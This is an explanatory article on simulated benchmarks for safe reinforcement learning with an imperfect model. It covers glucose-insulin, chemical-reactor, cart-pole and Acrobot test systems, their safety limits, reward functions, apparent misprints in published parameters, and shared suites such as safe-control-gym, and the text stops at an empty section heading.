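# Simulated safety-critical control benchmarks for reinforcement learning with an imperfect model

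## The test set-up and the concepts it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to control a system by trying actions and keeping to those that earn reward. This is dangerous when one wrong action can injure a patient or burst a reactor, so researchers who want to use it on such systems test it in simulation first. Because engineers and doctors often already have a rough model of the system, the tester gives the learner a deliberately inaccurate model.

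A learner might have to set insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas no longer makes enough insulin. It has no history with this patient, only a model fitted to other patients' records, which predicts how blood glucose will respond to a dose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it low enough to kill. This patient may also respond more strongly or more slowly than the model predicts. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) use a dosing problem like this one to motivate their method in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*. They test it on four simulated systems: two models of blood glucose, a chemical reactor, and a pole balanced on a cart.

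The main reason to simulate is that the learner finds out which doses are bad partly by giving them. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, think reinforcement learning has had limited success outside simulation because a real system would break before the learner found a good controller. Simulation is also fast. *Diabetes Technology*, a review from 2012, reports that simulating a full day of automatic insulin control takes under two seconds, but warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US drug regulator accepted one glucose simulator, UVA/Padova with its 300 virtual patients, as a substitute for animal trials in 2008.

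Learned controllers can be used on real patients, but their trial-and-error learning belongs in a simulator. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot crossover study in which a neural-network controller kept glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established model-based controller.

### States, actions and return

At each time step the learner observes the state $s$ of the system and picks an action $a$. The system moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward $r$, a number that measures how good the step was. In Tian and colleagues' simpler glucose system, a step lasts ten minutes. The learner observes the current glucose level, its change since the last reading and the time since the meal, and the action is an amount of insulin. The reward falls as glucose moves away from a healthy level, and it falls more steeply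 when glucose is too low than when it is too high.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the hours after a meal, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Most learners maximise the expected value of the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1 so later rewards count for less.

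That objective does not require the early episodes to be safe. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains that the learner usually starts with random actions, improves, and must repeatedly choose between the best action found so far and an untested one that might provide new information.

### Two ways to state safety

A doctor would probably state the safety requirement as a limit that glucose must never cross. In symbols, $g$ is a function of the state that is negative outside the safe region, and the requirement is

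$$g(s_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

If the limit is 70 mg/dL and $G$ is the glucose level, then $g(s) = G - 70$. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must not collide with anything. A collision depends on where the car is now, and an hour of careful driving beforehand does not offset it.

Much of the reinforcement learning literature asks for something weaker. It uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of the problem above: states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $C$, a number charged at each unsafe step and kept separate from the reward, and a budget $d$ for the expected sum:

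$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration.

A policy can satisfy the budget and still break the limit. Suppose an episode is one day of 144 ten-minute steps, each step below 70 mg/dL has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 1. One policy keeps glucose above the limit on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth day it leaves the patient below the limit for 30 steps (five hours). Its expected cost is 30/100 = 0.3 per day, which is within budget. A second policy dips below the limit for a single step every day, so its expected cost is 1, which also satisfies the budget. The second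 policy is more dangerous by the CMDP's measure because its expected cost is higher, but most doctors would surely disagree.

Brunke and colleagues rank safety guarantees in three levels. The strongest is a hard limit at every step, and the next is a limit that holds with a stated probability. They put a budget on expected cost in the lowest level, where a method only encourages safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) goes further and calls CMDP methods unsuitable for highly safety-critical domains because they guarantee the constraint only in expectation.

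*FISAR* (2020) points out that a limit on each step can be rewritten as a limit on a summed cost. Each step has a cost of 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and the costs are added without discounting over a finite episode. If the budget for this sum is zero, the two requirements are equivalent, because the expected number of violations is zero only if violations have probability zero. But a learner with no model has to estimate that expectation from experience, and it has little to estimate from until it has seen some violations. The conversion therefore doesn't help it when it first starts treating a patient.

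A learner has to look ahead to stay within a hard limit. Insulin acts with a delay, so glucose can be at a safe level now even though the insulin already in the body will soon take it below the limit, whatever the next dose. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safe states from viable ones. A state is viable if some policy can keep the system safe from there, with high probability, for a set number of steps, so the current state in the insulin example is safe but not viable.

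### The two-simulator loop

The test needs two simulators. One represents the true system, such as a patient, which the learner can act on but whose equations and parameters it cannot see. The other is the estimated model, which the learner can use freely. Model mismatch is any difference between the two that changes predictions. It is called parameter mismatch when the equations are the same but their parameter values differ, and structural mismatch when the equations themselves differ, for instance because the model leaves out a delay. Tian and colleagues give the two simulators different parameters, and for the glucose systems they derive the estimated parameters from measurements on real patients.

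The test then runs as follows.

1. The tester fixes the true system, the estimated model and the safety limits.
2. The learner uses the estimated model in whatever way its design allows. A planner predicts with it. A method with no place for a model can practise on it first, as if it were the patient. Tian and colleagues ran three of their comparison methods both with and without such practice.
3. The learner starts work on the true system. It observes, acts, receives the next observation and a reward, and updates its policy as the data come in.
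4. If the state crosses a safety limit, the tester counts a failure and ends the episode.
5. Once learning has settled, the tester runs the final policy with its exploratory randomness switched off and records the return.

The tester repeats the whole procedure with several random seeds (Tian and colleagues use five) because the random numbers at the start of a run can affect its results.

The loop records the number of failures and the return of the final policy. The number of failures, which Tian and colleagues count over the first 100 training episodes, measures training-time safety, meaning how little harm the learner does to the true system while still learning. The return measures how good a controller the learning produced. Neither measure can replace the other, because a controller that never learns may never fail, and a learner may fail dozens of times before it reaches an excellent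 policy.

Many simulated tests are not designed to record how a learner performs while it is still learning. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) reports a test on virtual adults, because experimenting with insulin doses on real patients is too dangerous. Each adult is simulated for 44 days. The first 30 days warm up the policy and only the last 14 are evaluated, so poor control in the first month would not count against the learner. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses 18 virtual patients for training, six for validation and six for testing. This set-up covers learning from other patients but omits the continued learning from a new one.

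### One life

Tian and colleagues call their setting "single-life", meaning that the controller, in this case the insulin learner, must avoid unsafe states from the first trial. They cite *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term for a different problem. In that paper, a robot has to fetch an object from a building damaged in a disaster. It has data from before the disaster, when the building was different, and it gets one long trial with no resets or human help. Chen and colleagues assume that the robot can get out of any state, so it can make any number of mistakes as long as it eventually gets the object.

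The simulated test is less strict than the setting it represents, because the simulator resets after each failure and the learner continues with the next episode. A test might therefore record a dozen failures where a real patient would have had one. The failure count helps rank methods that fail, but on a strict reading of the single-life rule, a method passes only if it never fails.

### Planning with a wrong model

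Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard way to put a model and a safety limit to work together. At time $t$ it searches for the best sequence of $N$ actions:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+N-1}} \; J_N(s_{t+N}) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} J(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad g(s_{t+i}) \ge 0, \quad a_{t+i} \in \mathcal{A}, \quad s_{t+i+1} = \tilde f(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed actions. $J$ penalises bad states along the plan, and $J_N$ penalises a bad final state; Tian and colleagues use the negative of the reward. Control engineers call these terms costs, but they are separate from the safety cost of a CMDP. The controller applies only the first action of the plan, measures the new state, and solves the problem again.

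The model error enters only through $\tilde f$, the estimated model. The limit $g$ is correct, but MPC checks it against predicted states. Suppose glucose is at 130 mg/dL, the target is 90, the lower limit is 70, and the model predicts a drop of 20 per unit of insulin. MPC gives two units, which should bring glucose to 90. If this patient's glucose really drops by 35 per unit, it ends up at 60 and breaks the limit, even though the predicted value was 20 mg/dL above it. If the true drop is only 10 per unit, glucose ends up at 110, which is within the limit but further from the target, so the return is lower. Whether a model error harms safety or performance therefore depends on its sign, at least while low glucose is the nearer danger.

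Planning again at every step corrects some of this, because each new plan starts from a measured state, but it cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received. Brunke and colleagues describe a more careful version, robust MPC, which adds a safety margin that the problem above lacks. It tightens the limits in the plan by enough to cover the largest error the designer allows for, which keeps the true system within the real limits as long as the error stays inside that bound. Robust MPC usually performs poorly because it always prepares for the worst case.

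### The learners

Several learning algorithms come up repeatedly in these tests.

- Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, maximises expected reward while acting as randomly as it can, and has no safety term.
- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips its objective so that no single update changes the policy too much, and ignores safety too.
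- CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), works on the CMDP and keeps each new policy close to the last one in order to bound how far the cost can overshoot the budget.
- Lagrangian methods subtract $\lambda$ times the excess cost from the return and adjust $\lambda$ as they learn, so that overspending the budget becomes more and more expensive.

CPO and the Lagrangian methods learn what is unsafe from the costs they incur. Cheng and colleagues write that a learner without a model must discover safety through interaction, so it may break the limits early on.

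Tian and colleagues' own method, RL-AR, runs MPC and SAC side by side and applies a weighted average of their actions,

$$a = \beta(s)\, a_{\text{MPC}} + (1 - \beta(s))\, a_{\text{SAC}}.$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ starts close to 1 in every state, so MPC mostly determines the action at first. The weight then decreases, giving SAC more influence, in states where the learner estimates that SAC's action will lead to a higher future return. In the early episodes, RL-AR is therefore roughly as safe as MPC, whose safety depends on the estimated model.

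### The pendulum with the wrong mass

Some control papers from the late 2010s already gave the learner a faulty model on purpose, usually testing it on a pendulum balanced upright. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) wrote the true dynamics as a known prior model plus an unknown error. The prior model was a linearised pendulum with too low a mass and no friction, so it had both parameter and structural mismatch. The best controller for that model pushed too weakly and kept the pendulum stable only within a small region. The learning algorithm started inside that region, collected data only where it could show that the pendulum would recover, and enlarged the region as the model improved, without the pendulum ever falling.

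Cheng and colleagues gave the learner a model of a pendulum with a mass and length of 1.4, when the true values were both 1. They added a safety filter, which checks each proposed action against a model and changes it if it looks unsafe. Their filter made the smallest change that would keep the state in the safe region. It estimated the model's error from data during learning and allowed for uncertainty in that estimate.

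*Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) doubled the error, using 1.8 for both mass and length. One controller in its comparison combined sampling-based MPC with a safety constraint from the same family as Cheng and colleagues' filter, but did not use data to correct the faulty model. This controller broke the angle limits despite the safety constraint.

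## The simulated systems and their safety limits

The number of failures in a test depends on the safety limits. For their four main systems, Tian and colleagues build the limits into the reward by giving the learner a large penalty when the state leaves a stated range. The system definitions contain no other limits, so the failure counts are presumably based on these ranges. A fifth system, Acrobot, described in an appendix, has a deadline instead of a range.

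| System | State variables | Actions | Time step | MPC looks ahead | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 3 | insulin | 10 min | 16 h 40 min | glucose 10–1,000 mg/dL |
| BiGlucose | 12 | insulin, glucagon | 10 min | 3 h 20 min | glucose 10–1,000 mg/dL |
| CSTR (chemical reactor) | 4 | feed, heat flow | 3 min | 1 h | two concentrations 0.1–2 mol/L, reactor 50–200 °C, cooling jacket 50–150 °C |
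| Cart Pole | 4 | horizontal force | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | cart within 2.4 m of the centre, pole within 12π/360 radians of upright |

### Glucose

The simpler patient is a version of what diabetes researchers call the minimal model. It has three equations:

$$\dot G = -p_1(G - G_b) - GX + D_t$$
$$\dot X = -p_2 X + p_3 (I - I_b)$$
$$\dot I = -n(I - I_b) + a_I$$

$G$ is the blood glucose level, $I$ is the insulin level, and $a_I$ is the insulin dose. $X$ is the delayed effect of the insulin, which removes glucose at a rate proportional to the amount present. $G_b$ and $I_b$ are the patient's baseline glucose and insulin levels, 138 mg/dL and 7 μU/mL. The meal enters as $D_t = 4e^{-0.01t}$, with $t$ in minutes, so it raises glucose fastest at the start.

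The controller cannot observe $I$ or $X$, which matters because most of a dose's effect comes after the next reading. In the true system, $n = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.005$ per minute, so extra insulin leaves the blood with a time constant of five minutes, while its effect fades with a time constant of 200 minutes. For a single brief dose, the last two equations imply that $X$ peaks about 19 minutes after the injection. Less than 3% of the dose's total effect (the integral of $X$) occurs by the next reading, and only 24% within an hour. A learner that judged a dose by the next reading would estimate that insulin has almost no effect, and would give more.

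The parameter $p_1$, which would pull glucose back towards its baseline without extra insulin, is zero. The meal therefore adds $4/0.01 = 400$ mg/dL in total, and the glucose of a patient who starts at 138 and receives no extra insulin rises towards 538 and does not fall back. That is dangerously high but well below the limit of 1,000. From that start, a controller that never gives insulin never fails, and a controller can fail only by giving so much insulin that glucose drops below 10.

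### The Magni reward

Both glucose systems use a reward that Tian and colleagues take from Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. It is the negative of the Magni risk function, which comes from a 2007 paper by the control engineer Lalo Magni and others. For BiGlucose, the reward inside the allowed range is

$$r = -10\,\big(3.35506\,[(\ln G)^{0.8353} - 3.7932]\big)^2,$$

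and outside the range it is −100,000. The Glucose version has the same formula without the factor of 10.

At a glucose level of 60 mg/dL, $\ln G$ is 4.094, and raising it to the power 0.8353 gives 3.246. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.547, multiplying by 3.35506 gives −1.836, and the square is 3.37. The reward is therefore −3.37 in Glucose and −33.7 in BiGlucose. The table gives the same calculation at two other levels. The last column shows an older risk index by Boris Kovatchev, which has the same form but different constants (1.509, 1.084 and 5.381).

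| Glucose level | Reward in Glucose | Reward in BiGlucose | Kovatchev risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg/dL | −3.37 | −33.7 | 13.6 |
| 120 mg/dL | −0.10 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 250 mg/dL | −1.57 | −15.7 | 22.4 |

The asymmetry is deliberate. Patek, Breton and colleagues note that a glucose level 40 mg/dL below a nominal 110 is a significant risk, while a level 40 above it would not cause major concern. The logarithm helps reflect this difference in risk because the low range is much narrower than the high one. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), which builds its reward on Kovatchev's index, gives 20–70 mg/dL and 180–600 mg/dL as examples of the low and high ranges.

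But the two functions rank the outer levels in the table differently. The Magni function assigns about twice as much risk to an hour at 60 mg/dL as to an hour at 250, while Kovatchev's index assigns less risk to the hour at 60. The Magni risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and Kovatchev's at about 112. The choice of risk function therefore partly determines what counts as good control.

The constant 3.35506 looks like a misprint of 3.5506, probably caused by typing an extra digit. Fox and colleagues write that the function gives a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. Both values come out at 25.0 with 3.5506, but at 22.3 with 3.35506. Tian and colleagues use the longer number, as does *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*. It does little harm because it lowers every risk by the same 11%, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as they stay inside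 the range. The missing factor of 10 in the Glucose reward is harmless in the same way, but it means that returns in Glucose can't be compared with returns in BiGlucose.

It is less certain that a high Magni return means good treatment. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in the target range and closeness to a target level, and found that the Magni reward worked best and led to less low glucose. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) compared several candidate rewards, day by day and patient by patient, with the measures that doctors use. The Magni reward was one of the two that correlated least with time in range and time below range. The simplest candidate, which only records whether glucose is in range, carried too little information about high levels, and controllers trained on it sometimes failed to bring glucose down after a meal. The two papers'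 findings are compatible, since a reward can be easy to learn from and still summarize the result poorly. They are a reason to report time below range separately from the return.

### BiGlucose

The second patient can also receive glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, so the controller can counteract an insulin overdose, which it cannot do in the simpler system. However, the model has 12 state variables, and the controller observes only one of them. As in Glucose, it also receives that variable's rate of change and the time since the meal.

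The variables form three groups:

- Two hold glucose. One is the glucose in the blood and the tissues that exchange with it quickly, and the other is the glucose in slower tissues.
- Six describe insulin. A dose passes through two compartments under the skin and enters the blood. From there it drives three separate effects: moving glucose into the slower tissues, using it up there, and reducing the amount that the body itself produces.
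- Four describe glucagon, which also passes through two compartments under the skin and enters the blood. The last variable is its effect on glucose.

Each insulin compartment has a time constant of 55 minutes, so a single dose enters the blood fastest 55 minutes after the injection, and its effects come even later. In the true system, the effect that moves glucose into the tissues has a time constant of 323 minutes, longer than the MPC's 200-minute prediction horizon. A plan can therefore satisfy the limit at every predicted step and still leave insulin acting after the plan ends. Glucose from the meal, which contains 80 grams of carbohydrate, is also delayed, arriving fastest at 40 minutes instead of immediately.

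Two terms in the equations change form at a threshold. The body's insulin-independent use of glucose is constant above 81 mg/dL and falls in proportion to glucose below it. The kidneys remove glucose only when the level is high. The derivative jumps at each threshold, which makes the problem harder for an MPC solver, since it uses derivatives to search for the best plan. The kidney term probably contains another misprint. Tian and colleagues put its threshold at 152 mg/dL, but their formula for the removal rate, $0.003(G/18 - 9)V_G$, reaches zero only at 162 and is slightly negative between the two levels, as if the kidneys were adding glucose to the blood.

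The reward depends on glucose alone, so a policy that gives large, offsetting doses of both hormones scores as well as one that gives little of either. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes*, which also computes doses of insulin and glucagon, avoids this by penalizing hormone use as well as glucose risk and by capping the total amount of each hormone.

### What "no failures" means for a patient

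A common target range for blood glucose in diabetes care is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Clinicians call anything below 70 low, and under treatment guidelines a level below 54 needs immediate treatment. The limits of 10 and 1,000 are far outside this range, and Fox and colleagues introduced them for a technical reason.

The Magni reward is never positive, so a learner that maximises the sum of rewards can do better by driving glucose to an unsafe level, which ends the episode early. Fox and colleagues removed this incentive with a penalty of 100,000 for any run that goes below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. The penalty is large enough because the worst reward inside that range is about −359 per step, at 10 mg/dL, and with their discount factor of 0.99 even an endless stay there adds up to only −35,900. When they adapted a trained controller to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to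 every reward, which also made longer episodes worthwhile.

Fox and colleagues call levels outside these bounds dangerous, but to show that their controller was safe, they measured the total time that their virtual patients spent with low glucose. That time fell from 4,610 days under a baseline controller to 6 days under theirs. Their simulated glucose sensor reports only values between 40 and 400 mg/dL, so it would never report a value at either bound.

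If Tian and colleagues count failures at the same bounds, a record of no failures is weak evidence for a method, because it means only that glucose never fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. A controller could hold a patient at 40 mg/dL for three hours without adding to the count. The patient in the earlier MPC example, who ended up at 60, would not count either. Low glucose does reduce the return, but the return also reflects everything else that happened in the episode. A failure at these bounds is good evidence against a method, since a real patient below 10 mg/dL would be in a coma or dead.

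Tighter limits are possible, at least in simulation. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2008) reported a trial on 100 virtual patients with a target range of 90 to 180 mg/dL. One of the controllers, a nonlinear MPC, had to plan for glucose above 90. A simpler linear controller without this requirement also kept all 100 patients above 90 once it had settled, provided it was given the size and time of each meal. However, Magni and colleagues had tuned it separately for each patient, an advantage a learner would not have with a new patient.

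Wide limits can help during training. If every episode ended at 70 mg/dL, a learner that often gave too much insulin would rarely see what happens next and would have less data to learn from. The limit that ends an episode can differ from the one that defines harm, so a tester can let the simulation continue below 70 and assign a cost to each step spent there. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar, with a cost that depends on both the glucose level and its rate of change, and a separate penalty for runs that end early.

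### The stirred tank reactor

A continuous stirred tank reactor (CSTR) is a tank into which raw material flows steadily while the mixture flows out. Chemical A turns into B, the product. B then turns into C, and some of A turns into D instead. C and D are waste. The controller sets the feed rate $a_F$ and the heat flow $a_Q$ to a jacket around the tank, and it observes all four state variables: the concentrations $C_A$ and $C_B$, the reactor temperature $T_R$ and the jacket temperature $T_K$.

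The three reactions, A to B, B to C and A to D, run at speeds $v_1 = K_1 C_A$, $v_2 = K_2 C_B$ and $v_3 = K_3 C_A^2$. Heat passes from the tank to the jacket at the rate $Q = K_w A_R (T_R - T_K)$. The state then changes as follows:

$$\dot C_A = -v_1 - v_3 + a_F(C_{A,0} - C_A)$$
$$\dot C_B = v_1 - v_2 - a_F C_B$$
$$\dot T_R = a_F(T_{in} - T_R) - \frac{H_{ab} v_1 + H_{bc} v_2 + H_{ad} v_3}{\rho C_p} - \frac{Q}{\rho C_p V_R}$$
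$$\dot T_K = \frac{Q + a_Q}{m_k C_{p,k}}$$

The first fraction in the third equation is the heat from the three reactions. The remaining symbols are constants such as densities, heat capacities and the wall area.

The difficulty lies in the rate coefficients $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$, which depend exponentially on temperature. In the estimated model the first is

$$K_1 = 1.287 \times 10^{12}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{-9758.3}{T_R + 273.15}\Big) \text{ per hour}.$$

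This is about 5.7 at 100 °C and 11.2 at 110 °C, so it roughly doubles with a ten-degree rise. The reactions that make C and D also release heat, so a hotter tank produces heat faster, which is how a reactor runs out of control. Tian and colleagues write that crossing the limits on the concentrations or the reactor temperature could cause tank failure or even an explosion.

Each step's reward includes a penalty of 100 times the squared distance between $C_B$ and 0.6 mol/L, and a breach subtracts a further 10,000. Since $C_B$ starts at 0.5 mol/L, the distance penalty is about 1 for each of the first steps.

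The limit on $C_A$ rules out one way of reaching the target. In the estimated model $K_1$ and $K_2$ are equal, and if the reaction to D is ignored, two steady feed rates hold $C_B$ at 0.6 at any fixed temperature. A learner that controlled only $C_B$ could find either one. The lower rate, 0.16 times $K_1$, leaves $C_A$ at 0.7 mol/L. The higher rate, 6.3 times $K_1$, moves material through the tank so fast that little of it reacts, and $C_A$ settles at 4.4 mol/L, more than twice the limit.

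The temperature limit is looser. The feed enters at 130 °C, and the upper limit is 200 °C, where the first reaction runs about 36 times as fast. As with glucose, a controller could perform very badly before its run counted as a failure.

The published equation for $K_3$ uses the activation energy of the reaction from B to C. The parameter list gives a separate value for the side reaction from A to D, but no equation uses it. At 110 °C, the published equation makes the side reaction about 23 times slower in the estimated model than the listed value would. The choice between the two values matters to anyone rebuilding the reactor from the paper, because the side reaction releases the most heat per mole.

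Tests of reinforcement learning on chemical processes rarely use the same safety limits. *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated processes for such tests, lets the user configure constraints, disturbances and rewards, so the user decides what counts as a violation. *PC-Gym* lists online learning, for cases where a learner has little data, as a possible addition. Tian and colleagues test learning in those cases.

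### Cart Pole

A pole stands on a cart by a hinge, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position $x$, the pole's angle $\theta$ from upright, and the speed of each, all of which the controller observes. With $a_f$ as the action,

$$d = \frac{10 a_f}{m_p + m_c} + \mu l\, \dot\theta^2 \sin\theta, \qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{g \sin\theta - d\cos\theta}{l\,\big(\tfrac{4}{3} - \mu \cos^2\theta\big)}, \qquad \ddot x = d - \mu l\, \ddot\theta \cos\theta.$$

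Here $m_p$ and $m_c$ are the masses of the pole and cart, $\mu = m_p/(m_p + m_c)$ is the pole's share of the total mass, and $l$ sets the length of the pole. The reward is $-1000\,\theta^2 - \max(0, |x| - 0.25)$, with a further −10,000 for a breach. A tilt of one degree lowers the reward by 0.30 per step and a tilt of six degrees lowers it by 11, while a cart at the end of its track lowers it by only 2.15. The learner therefore gains much more from keeping the pole upright than from keeping the cart central.

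Tian and colleagues give the limit on the pole's angle as $12\pi/360$ radians, or 6 degrees. The pole also starts at a tilt of 6 degrees, so every episode would begin exactly on the limit. Their system adapts the Cart Pole in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test systems for reinforcement learning, where the limit is $12 \times 2\pi/360$ radians, or 12 degrees. The limit printed in the paper is most likely missing a factor of 2.

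The difference matters for reproducing the failure counts. With no push, the pole in the true system takes 17 steps, about a third of a second, to tip from 6 to 12 degrees. If the limit is 12 degrees, the MPC's 20-step horizon is just long enough to predict this failure. With a limit of 6 degrees the task would still be possible, since an immediate push of just over 1.1 newtons towards the side where the pole leans would start to bring it back. But a learner whose first random push went the wrong way would fail almost at once, however well it might later perform.

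Gymnasium's version gives one point for every step that the pole stays up, so a longer episode always scores higher. Tian and colleagues' reward is never positive. With that reward alone, an agent could reduce its total loss by letting the pole fall quickly, which is the same problem that Fox and colleagues had with glucose. The penalty of 10,000 also removes that incentive.

### Acrobot

Acrobot, also adapted from Gymnasium, consists of two links joined end to end that start out hanging from a fixed pivot. The controller applies torque only at the joint between the links and must swing the free end of the lower link above a given height as fast as possible. Because the pivot has no motor, the controller cannot simply lift the links and has to build up speed by swinging them back and forth. The lower link is 10% longer in the true system than in the estimated model.

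An Acrobot episode fails if the tip does not reach the target height within 400 steps. No position of the links is unsafe, so there is no limit of the form $g(s) \ge 0$ on their angles and speeds. A tester could add a clock to the state and forbid a low tip at a late time. But Tian and colleagues list a planning horizon of 20 steps for every system except Glucose, and with that horizon the deadline would affect the plan only in the last 20 steps, when it may be too late to build up a swing. They include Acrobot because its failure is hard to write as a constraint.

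Acrobot fits the single-life setting less well. A learner that misses the deadline has not damaged anything, and in most real versions of the task it could continue and succeed at step 450. Acrobot's failure count measures slowness, so it would make little sense to add it to the counts of overdoses and fallen poles in the other systems.

### Why small unstable systems recur

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a pendulum, as did Cheng and colleagues. It closely resembles Cart Pole but has a motor at the pivot instead of a moving cart. Cheng and colleagues also simulated five cars in a line, where the learner drove the fourth and had to save fuel without hitting the car in front or being hit from behind. Some newer tests use a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers.

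Most of these systems are small. A pendulum, for example, has two state variables, so a researcher can plot the whole safe region and see where a learner left it. The equations are also short enough to solve thousands of times, for many seeds and many sizes of model error. If the system is unstable, a controller can't look safe by doing nothing. A learner that never pushes in Cart Pole fails in every episode, whereas one that never gives insulin in Glucose can avoid every safety violation while the patient's blood glucose is at 538 mg/dL.

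The cart-pole system cannot test how a controller handles long delays between an action and its effect, because a bad push changes the pole's angle within a fraction of a second and the next push can often correct it. In the glucose systems, a bad insulin dose has barely begun to act by the next reading, and in the simpler of these systems the controller has no way to counteract it.

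## Shared suites and what they let a tester change

Tian and colleagues assembled their own test systems, so another group must rebuild those systems, including the misprints, to compare results. A shared suite avoids this problem by providing a collection of simulated systems that anyone can download, with common software for running a learner on them.

The two-simulator test requires a suite with safety limits, a way to change the true system's dynamics, and an estimated model to give the learner. Of the six suites below, which appeared between 2019 and 2025, only safe-control-gym has all three.

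### Two descriptions of one drone

Yuan, Hall and colleagues built *safe-control-gym* (paper 2021, revised 2022) so that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers could test their methods on the same systems. Most reinforcement learning suites use the interface of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, in which the learner sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. That is enough for SAC, but MPC also needs equations to predict the system's behavior and limits to respect when planning. The group says on its website, dynsyslab, that the lack of these equations and limits had made Gym less appealing to control researchers.

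The suite started with three systems, all unstable. One is a cart-pole with the same equations as Tian and colleagues' version. The other two are simplified quadrotors. The one-dimensional quadrotor moves only up and down:

$$\ddot z = T/m - g,$$

where $z$ is its height, $T$ the total thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The two-dimensional quadrotor also moves sideways and tilts:

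$$\ddot x = \frac{(T_1 + T_2)\sin\theta}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = \frac{(T_1 + T_2)\cos\theta}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}.$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the thrusts of the two pairs of propellers, $\theta$ is the tilt, $d$ is the lever arm of each pair, and $I_{yy}$ is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the drone is to turn. The drone can only move sideways by tilting, which reduces its lift. To hold its height at a tilt of 30 degrees, it needs 15% more thrust than when hovering, and it then accelerates sideways at 5.7 m/s².

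In each system the controller must hold a fixed state or follow a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight. The reward is the negative of the quadratic penalty that control engineers commonly minimise, so a learner and an MPC can optimise the same objective.

The true system runs in PyBullet, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move under forces. The estimated model is separate and consists of the equations above, written in CasADi, a symbolic mathematics tool that can also calculate the derivatives an MPC solver needs. At the start of each episode, the software returns these equations along with the limits, the penalty and the target. PPO and SAC do not use the equations.

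### Mismatch as a controlled variable

Because the equations are separate from the physics engine, a tester can put a wrong number in the equations and leave the true system alone. Suppose the one-dimensional drone has mass $m$, but the equations contain a mass $\tilde m$. A simple controller might set the thrust to

$$T = \tilde m g - k_p (z - z^*) - k_d \dot z,$$

where $z^*$ is the target height and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are positive constants. Once the drone is at rest, the thrust must equal its true weight $mg$, so

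$$z - z^* = \frac{(\tilde m - m)\,g}{k_p}.$$

If the estimated mass is correct, the drone settles at the target. If the estimate is too high, the drone settles above the target, and doubling the error doubles the distance. If a safety limit caps the drone's height, the tester can start with no error and increase it until the drone exceeds the limit.

The tester could change the true system instead, but that would also change the task. In the cart-pole, a longer pole falls more slowly and gives the controller more time to react. If a tester lengthened the true pole and a method then failed less often, the method might have coped well with the wrong model, or the task might have become easier. When only the estimated model changes, the task stays the same, so any consistent rise in failures must come from the model.

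A tester's control over the model mismatch isn't perfect. Some parameter changes don't affect predictions. For example, doubling both $d$ and $I_{yy}$ creates no mismatch, because the tilt equation depends only on their ratio. Controllers can also add errors. The suite's linear MPC uses a linear approximation of the equations, so its model of the cart-pole and the two-dimensional drone has a structural mismatch even when every parameter is correct.

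The size of the error also needs a clear definition. Yuan and colleagues gave some controllers a model with parameters "overestimated by 150%". This literally means 2.5 times the true values, but people sometimes use the phrase to mean 1.5 times. In the hovering example, the drone would be three times as far from its target under the first reading as under the second.

### Limits and disturbances

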